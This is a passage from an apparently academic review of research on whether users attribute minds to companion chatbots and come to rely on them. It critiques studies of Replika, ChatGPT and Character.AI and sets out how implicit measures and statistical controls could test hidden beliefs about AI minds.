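The results from the games group give reason to doubt this interpretation. People who attributed mental states to word games more strongly also reported larger effects on their social lives, and the link (0.31) was almost as strong as for Replika. Believing that Wordle has a mind seems unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships. Some participants may have given higher ratings to whatever the researchers asked about. The groups differed mainly in the first step, where a desire for connection predicted anthropomorphism of Replika but not of the games.

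But a habit of giving high ratings can't explain everything. On day 21, people who anthropomorphised Replika more were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71), while the correlation was only 0.16 for the games. Replika may have helped them, or a favourable impression of it may have raised both ratings. Scores on the separate social health questionnaire, which had no questions about Replika, were unrelated to anthropomorphism. As with advice on facts, ratings of a chatbot's mind predicted other ratings of the chatbot better than they predicted other outcomes.

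None of these outcomes measures reliance. Someone who says Replika helped her get on with her sister may need it less as a result. The follow-up came closer, but the researchers used it only to compare the two groups and didn't report whether the people who kept chatting were those who had seen the most humanlike qualities in Replika.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. In the main experiment, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

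People who used the relationship-seeking versions of the AI were sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, than people who used the relationship-avoiding versions. Their reliance was also 2.7 points higher. The reliance measure included acting on the AI's advice and using its information, as well as wanting to discuss problems with it, so it partly measured deference. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

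People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, not the most extreme version. If displays of feeling created attachment simply by suggesting a mind, more displays should have created more attachment. People may have found the extreme version fake or tiring.

The changes over time are also hard to explain by mind attribution alone. Sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, while their sense that it understood them and was aware of their thoughts and feelings fell by about 1.7 points a week. These are group averages, so the individuals who felt most understood may still have been the saddest.

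Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 two written conversations about a pupil whose ideas classmates had ignored. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar guidance but said that AI doesn't experience feelings. The adolescents rated the caring chatbot higher on humanlikeness (4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.30) and emotional closeness (3.62, compared with 2.83). More of them preferred the caring chatbot, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the others.

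The adolescents read both conversations but took part in neither, and Kim and colleagues measured the chatbot's appeal rather than reliance on it. The chatbot that denied having feelings also sounded more impersonal, with phrases such as "Research shows", so the caring chatbot's warmth alone may have raised its ratings for both humanlikeness and closeness. A good further test would use a chatbot that says it has no feelings but is otherwise just as warm.

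### Which comes first?

Suppose a user thinks her chatbot can care about her, and also depends on it. She may depend on it because she thinks it cares. Or she may have started using it for comfort and come to see it as caring after months of confiding in it, perhaps partly to make sense of how much it matters to her. It is also possible that she was lonely, or anxious about being abandoned, and that this led to both. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each predicts a different result if researchers change one thing at a time:

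| Explanation | What researchers would change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind leads to reliance | What users think of the chatbot, but not its replies | Reliance changes |
| Reliance leads to seeing a mind | How much users turn to it for comfort | Mind attribution changes |
| Loneliness or attachment anxiety leads to both | How lonely or insecure users feel | Both change |

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried the first of these experiments. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and a museum, and gave each person one of two descriptions of a Replika chatbot called Jackie. One said that Jackie's warmth was based on "deep mind and emotion", and the other said that there was no mind or emotion behind it. After chatting with Jackie for 15 minutes, participants rated its potential as a companion.

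Most were sceptical, but those who had read that Jackie had a mind were less sceptical about feeling in tune with it. The description made no significant difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. The evidence is weak, partly because it is unclear whether the descriptions changed what participants believed about Jackie's mind. When participants described Jackie in their own words, the two groups were equally likely to suggest that it had a mind. The published statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports a difference of 0.42 points between the groups on a seven-point scale, with a p-value of 0.04. Given the reported spread of scores, the p-value should be about 0.3. Fifteen minutes is also too short for most people to become dependent on anything.

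The experiment by Kirk and colleagues provides some evidence for the second explanation. They reported that people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious shifted after four weeks of exposure. Using a chatbot can therefore change what people think about AI minds, but using it isn't the same as relying on it. To test the effect of reliance, researchers could ask some users to take their worries to the chatbot for a month, and others to take theirs to a diary or a friend.

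Researchers can also learn something about whether mind attribution or dependence comes first by measuring both repeatedly. If mind attribution comes first, a user who attributes more of a mind to the AI than usual one week should become more dependent the next. Fang and colleagues couldn't test this because they measured dependence every week but asked how people saw ChatGPT only at the end. Guingrich and Graziano measured both anthropomorphism and its supposed effects three times. They could have checked whether anthropomorphism on day 7 predicted later changes in reported effects, or the reverse, but their published analyses use averages or compare answers from the same day.

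Evidence for the third explanation depends on whether researchers measure loneliness or a wish for company. In the Replika experiment, people who were lonelier at the start did not anthropomorphise the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.03), but people who wanted company did. Initial loneliness did not significantly predict later dependence on ChatGPT either. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a lonely person may distrust others and have stopped looking for contact, so a wish to connect may matter more than loneliness.

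They also cite experiments that changed how people felt. In one, people told they were likely to end up alone attributed more mind to AI. In another, people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely anthropomorphised a robot more. These experiments support the link from loneliness to mind attribution but didn't measure reliance. Bartz and colleagues (2016) found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and in Yan and colleagues' study, simulated users with anxiety about relationships behaved consistently with this. However, a general measure of attachment to other people, which included such anxiety, did not significantly predict dependence on ChatGPT.

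Using a chatbot can also change how lonely someone is. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness before and after people interacted with an AI companion, and found that it fell. If the relief is only temporary, a dependent user might seem less lonely than usual when a researcher questions her right after a conversation.

The evidence on displacement also leaves the order of events unclear. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured all three at the same time, so people who had few chances to meet others may have turned to chatbots instead. Even if chatbots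 did displace contact, the estimated effect on well-being through this route was only about 0.02 standard deviations per standard deviation of engagement. These results also concern how people used chatbots, not whether they saw a mind in them.

### When two questionnaires ask the same thing

A correlation between mind attribution and reliance can be misleading if the two questionnaires overlap. Suppose each has four items, one item appears in both, and the different items all have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The total scores would still correlate at 0.25, solely because of the repeated item.

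Researchers seldom use the same item word for word to measure both belief in an AI's mind and attachment to the AI, but some items are similar. Guingrich and Graziano's anthropomorphism questionnaire asks whether Replika has "consciousness of me" and understands that the user is conscious. Kirk and colleagues treat feeling that the AI is aware of one's thoughts and feelings as a sign of attachment, along with feeling understood and connected. A correlation between the two questionnaires would therefore partly reflect that both measure the belief that an AI is aware of the user.

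The companionship scale in Banks and Li's study has a similar problem. One of its two parts covers feeling in tune with a machine and sharing care and experience with it. Participants who had already said that AI can feel gave Jackie higher scores on this part, but someone who thinks an AI can't feel anything could hardly say it cares.

Even a dependence questionnaire can presuppose that the chatbot has a mind. Fang and colleagues used one that includes the item "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". A user who would be miserable without ChatGPT might still disagree, because she doesn't think software can distance itself from anyone. The trust questionnaires in that study also covered users' emotional bond with the chatbot, which may help explain why trust predicted dependence best.

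Researchers could avoid much of this by removing items about being understood, cared for or connected from one side of the comparison. They could also use outcomes that involve no opinion about the chatbot, such as minutes of use, how many friends a user saw that week, or whether the user opens the app again after the study ends.

### The one indirect measure

None of the longitudinal studies above used an indirect measure of mind attribution. The closest test is an earlier experiment in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (Lee and Hahn, 2024). In it, 137 people in South Korea told a scripted chatbot called Allen about a stressful event involving another person. Allen asked everyone questions about the event. It also gave some people advice and told others that it understood how they felt.

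Afterwards, participants answered four direct questions about whether Allen could think, act, and feel pain or fear. They then saw a cartoon in which Allen receives a disappointing present but says it likes the gift, and wrote why they thought Allen said so. Two coders counted an explanation as implicit mind attribution if it mentioned a mental state, as in "It might not want to hurt the giver's feelings." Explanations about the algorithm did not count. By this measure, 83 of the 137 participants attributed a mind to Allen.

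Participants who did so rated Allen's messages as more effective (4.6 out of 7, compared with 4.0). The direct questions separated people better, with averages of 5.1 and 3.9. The indirect measure mattered most when Allen offered sympathy:

| What Allen offered | Mental explanation | No mental explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Questions and advice | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Questions and sympathy | 4.5 | 3.2 |

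Sympathy didn't make the messages more effective, even for people who explained Allen's behaviour in mental terms. It mainly put off those who gave other explanations, perhaps because they thought Allen was pretending to understand them. This difference between sympathy and questions alone was statistically significant, but the corresponding difference for advice was not.

It is doubtful whether the cartoon reveals an unspoken belief. Lee and Hahn report that the present was not the one Allen wanted, so the story gave Allen a desire before participants explained its behaviour. A participant who wrote that Allen wanted to be polite may only have been continuing the story, as she might when explaining why a cartoon mouse hides from a cat. Lee and Hahn also analysed the two measures separately, so it is unclear whether adding the explanations would have improved predictions from the four direct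 questions.

Participants had one short conversation and then rated how helpful the messages were, so the outcome wasn't reliance either. Someone can find a chatbot's sympathy helpful on a bad day and never open the app again. People may also write to a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake, even if they find its messages mediocre.

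## What would a valid test of unspoken beliefs about AI minds look like?

To find an unspoken belief about a chatbot's mind, researchers would have to show that users believe a particular statement about it without knowing that they do. To show that the belief matters, they would also have to link it to something users do. Nobody appears to have published a study of chatbot users that attempts all of this. But psychologists have developed most of the methods needed to do so in order to study other topics, and researchers could combine them in one study.

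### One claim about one chatbot

A valid test would start with a claim that can be true or false, such as "this chatbot can feel hurt". A vaguer idea, such as "users see it as human", could refer to either the chatbot's manners or its mind. Every participant should already use that chatbot, because people may think differently about their own chatbot than about chatbots in general.

The researchers would then choose a behaviour that fits the claim. Someone who thinks a chatbot can feel hurt may find it hard to leave when it seems upset. On some evenings, the chatbot could tell a participant that it is sad to see her go. On others, it could ask one more question about her day, which also invites her to stay but doesn't suggest that leaving would hurt it. The researchers would measure how much longer she stays on the sad evenings than on the others, averaged over several weeks. They would take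 the times from the app's logs, so her rating habits couldn't affect the result. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive messages that may be meant to influence them.

### Testing statements instead of associations

An Implicit Association Test (IAT) that pairs "chatbot" with "hurt" can't show whether a user thinks chatbots feel hurt or cause it. Some newer response-time tests use whole statements instead.

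One candidate is the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure (IRAP). In a version about chatbots, the screen might show "This chatbot can" or "This chatbot cannot" with a phrase such as "feel hurt". In one block, the user has to respond as if the chatbot had feelings, and in another as if it had none. Researchers infer the user's belief from the block in which they respond faster and more accurately. *The relational responding task* (De Houwer, Heider and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which the IRAP separated two beliefs that an Implicit Association Test (IAT) can't distinguish. Students with symptoms of depression scored lower for "I am good" than for "I want to be good", while other students showed the opposite pattern.

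The IRAP is hard to do, partly because the keys for "correct" and "false" usually swap from trial to trial. More than 20% of the students in that study failed to complete it. The evidence for its validity is also disputed. *Error Report #3* re-examined a meta-analysis of how well the IRAP predicts clinically relevant outcomes and reported that 23 of the 56 results involved no variable other than the IRAP itself.

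De Houwer and colleagues designed the Relational Responding Task to be easier. The keys stay the same, and participants respond to full sentences. In the first study, 49 Flemish students responded as if they believed that Flemish people were more intelligent than immigrants, then as if they believed the reverse. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with their stated opinions, and only two students had to be excluded for making too many mistakes. But the students took about a second and a half per statement, and in the block that matched their own view they may have just said what they thought. The study didn't test whether the scores predicted behaviour.

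Both tasks measure only one belief at a time, but the Propositional Evaluation Paradigm, which Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019) review in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, can cover many. A participant reads a sentence word by word, such as "Milk is red", then sees the word "true" or "false" and has to press the matching key. She doesn't have to judge the sentence, but if she automatically registers it as false, she should be quicker to press "false" than "true". On some trials, she has to say whether the sentence contained a spelling mistake, so she can't ignore the sentences. In a study of beliefs about immigrants, scores on this task predicted how much effort people put into raising money for refugees.

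This task would suit the chatbot study best. Researchers could mix "This chatbot can feel hurt" with "A dog can feel hurt" and "A toaster can feel hurt". In the direct version, participants would read the same sentences at the same pace and use the same keys, but press "true" or "false" according to their own opinion. The two measures would then have good structural fit, although the direct one would produce choices and the other would produce response-time differences in milliseconds.

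The dog and the toaster also give the two measures common reference points, which a correlation between them lacks. If a user's stated opinions about the chatbot were closer to those about the toaster, but her response times were closer to those for the dog, a hidden belief would be plausible. It wouldn't be certain, because a sentence may also seem true to her if she has seen the same idea in many films.

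### Agency, experience and two kinds of measure

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait researchers want to measure and the method they use. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. The table shows this comparison for agency ("This chatbot can make plans") and experience ("This chatbot can feel hurt"), with invented figures. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

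| | Direct agency | Direct experience | Indirect agency | Indirect experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct agency** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Direct experience** | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| **Indirect agency** | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| **Indirect experience** | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

In the invented tests, direct and indirect measures of the same trait correlate at 0.35. Campbell and Fiske require this correlation to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. The latter is 0.15, so the tests meet both requirements.

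The measures fail Campbell and Fiske's next requirement, that two measures of the same trait should agree better than measures of different traits that use the same method. The indirect tests of agency and experience correlate at 0.55, which is higher than either test's correlation with the direct measure of the same trait. Both tests may largely measure how well people cope with timed tasks. The last requirement is that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Checking a pattern takes at least three traits, so the researchers could add liking ("This chatbot is pleasant"). They could then also check whether their test of hurt feelings mainly measures fondness for the chatbot.

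Real tests often do worse than the invented ones. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for each trait. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at 0.16 or less. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues propose an updated matrix that uses correlations between the underlying traits, estimated from several items per trait.

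The matrix treats agreement between direct and indirect measures as evidence of validity, but the two should disagree if users hold beliefs they don't report. A low correlation could therefore mean either that the indirect test is invalid or that it has detected those beliefs. The best solution is to add another indirect method that works differently, such as coding how users explain the chatbot's behaviour. If both indirect methods identified the same users as believing that the chatbot can feel hurt, and the direct measure did not, skill at timed tasks would be a poor explanation for the results.

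### Checks on the indirect test

A valid study would test everyone at least twice, a few weeks apart. IAT scores are consistent within a sitting but less stable over time, and Greenwald and colleagues attribute this gap to something systematic that differs between occasions. For chatbots, this might be a user's mood or a conversation she has just had. Testing some users right after a conversation and others the next morning would show how much a recent conversation affects scores.

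A score also has to be precise to support conclusions about one person. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, analysed six indirect measures using data from thousands of people. On a race IAT, a D score of 0.35, which the test's public website used to call a moderate bias, had a margin of error that ran from 0.02 to 0.68, so the person's bias could have been anywhere from almost nothing to strong. Halving a margin like this takes about four times as many trials. The chatbot study could therefore compare groups of users, but it would probably be wrong to tell an individual that she has a hidden belief.

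A valid test should give different scores to groups known to hold different beliefs. Users who sincerely say that their companion chatbot has feelings should respond to "This chatbot can feel hurt" more as they do to a true sentence than people who firmly deny it do. But believers may also have read and written such sentences more often, so the researchers should include people who have spent years arguing publicly that chatbots can't feel anything. If these critics scored like the believers, the test would be measuring familiarity with the idea.

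Scores should also change when researchers change what people believe. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy and sentience as separate ideas that people can have about an AI, and an experiment could encourage one at a time. Some users might read that a new version of the chatbot has states that work like hurt feelings, and others that it can plan weeks ahead. Each description should mainly affect responses to the matching statement, "can feel hurt" or "can make plans". Another group would read a denial full of emotional words, such as "it cannot feel hurt, sad or lonely". If the denial also made "can feel hurt" seem truer, the scores would reflect the words rather than the claim.

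A test could pass all these checks and still measure a belief that users know they have. The researchers would therefore ask users to predict their results for perhaps 20 statements before taking the test, then correlate each user's predictions with their scores. Accurate predictions would be evidence that users are aware of the belief, but noise in the scores limits how high the correlation can be. If the differences between a user's 20 scores had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. Researchers should then compare the user's correlation with 0.71, not 1.

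### Separating automatic from controlled responses

A user who concentrates well will make few mistakes in the sentence task whatever she believes. Process models try to separate such influences by estimating them from the pattern of right and wrong responses. In a simple model, a user deliberately follows the instruction on the screen with probability C. When she fails to, she presses "true" with probability A, which depends on how true the sentence seems to her. This gives two equations:

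correct responses when told to press "true" = C + (1 − C) × A

mistakes when told to press "false" = (1 − C) × A

Suppose a user is right on 92% of trials when told to press "true" and wrong on 12% when told to press "false". Subtracting the second figure from the first gives C = 0.80, so A = 0.12 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.60. Another user is right on 96% and wrong on 6% of the same two kinds of trial. Her C is higher, at 0.90, but her A is still 0.60. She makes half as many mistakes because she has better control, and the sentence seems equally true to both users. To allow for a general habit of pressing "true", the researchers would compare A with its value for the sentences about the dog and the toaster.

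Meissner and colleagues recommend a more elaborate model for the IAT, called ReAL. It separates associations from deliberately working out the right key and from recoding, in which people simplify the task by sorting everything on one shared feature, such as pleasantness. It also estimates associations for each category separately, whereas an ordinary IAT score only compares the two. In one study, ReAL's estimate of associations from an IAT about fruit and chocolate predicted how much chocolate people ate while watching a video, but the ordinary D score did not.

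These models depend on their assumptions, such as ReAL's assumption that people recode only in the easier block. ReAL was also built for the IAT, so the researchers would have to validate a separate model for statements. People may also make too few mistakes. The Flemish students made errors on about 11% of statements, or four or five in a block of 40, which is far too few to estimate several processes precisely in one person. Even a precise estimate of an automatic response wouldn't show that the user is unaware of it. Corneille and Gawronski recommend using process models with self-reports too.

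### How much would the indirect test add?

Suppose the direct measure correlates at 0.30 with how much longer users stay when the chatbot seems sad. The indirect measure correlates with it at 0.20, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.30. Together they explain

(0.30² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 10.3%

of the variation in behaviour. The direct measure alone explains 9%, so the indirect measure adds about 1.3 percentage points. This is a realistic figure, as Meissner and colleagues put the IAT's contribution beyond self-reports at between 1% and 5%.

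Detecting such a small addition takes a large sample. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. To calculate the sample size, they first divide the added share by the share that remains unexplained, which gives 0.0133 / 0.897, or about 0.0148. They then divide 7.85, the constant for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, by that result, which gives roughly 530 participants. About 85 would be enough to detect the direct measure's correlation of 0.30.

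Tests of statements can sometimes help predict behavior. *An implicit measure of growth mindset uniquely predicts post-failure learning behavior* (2024) reports this for a test of beliefs about intelligence. But even if the chatbot study found the extra 1.3 points with 530 users, something other than a hidden belief might explain the gain.

### When the direct measure is a poor control

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, explain why with an example about ice cream. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. The link disappears if researchers control for the recorded temperature. But in a simulation of 120 days where they had only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, ice cream sales still correlated with drownings at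 0.33 after controlling for the ratings. Across 10,000 repetitions, they found a false link 92% of the time. The ratings were too noisy to remove the whole effect of the heat, and ice cream sales carried some of the missing information about it.

In the chatbot study, the questionnaire could play the part of the heat ratings. Imagine that users have only one belief about whether the chatbot can feel hurt, that they are fully aware of it, and that it correlates with their behaviour at 0.447. If this belief accounts for 45% of the variance in the direct measure and 20% of the variance in the indirect one, the expected correlations are:

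- direct measure and behaviour: 0.447 × √0.45 ≈ 0.30
- indirect measure and behaviour: 0.447 × √0.20 ≈ 0.20
- direct and indirect measures: √(0.45 × 0.20) = 0.30

These are the same correlations as in the example above. The indirect measure would add 1.3 points even though nobody had a hidden belief, because two noisy measures of one belief are more accurate together than either is alone. With 530 participants, the researchers would have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, which they could easily mistake for evidence of a separate, unconscious belief.

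In that case, they would do better to improve the questionnaire. Doubling its length with equally good questions would raise its reliability from 0.45 to 0.62. The longer questionnaire alone would explain about 12.4% of the variation in behaviour, more than the original questionnaire and the response-time test together.

A larger sample makes a study more likely to find an added contribution that isn't there. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, studies with 300 participants, moderate correlations (0.4) and reliabilities of 0.4 made this mistake 19% of the time, when the error rate should be 5%. With 3,000 participants, the rate was 48%, even though the correlations were weaker (0.3). Raising the reliabilities to 0.8 reduced the rate in the larger studies only to 16%.

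Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several items per measure to estimate measurement error and allow for it. The result then depends on how reliable the measures are. If the direct measure in the example had a reliability of 0.8 and the indirect one 0.5, the same correlations would imply that the indirect measure captures something the direct one doesn't, which adds about two percentage points after correction. If the researchers had only one question about hurt feelings, they couldn't estimate its reliability from the data, but they could repeat the analysis with a range of assumed values and report how reliable the question would have to be for their conclusion to hold.

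This correction often requires more participants. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 (slightly weaker than the 0.12 in the chatbot example) took about 800 people when the control was measured without error. When the control had a reliability of 0.8 and overlapped heavily with the measure of interest, it took about 1,600, and with a reliability of 0.4, tens of thousands. The simulations assumed that the measure of interest had no error, so a real response-time test would need even more people.
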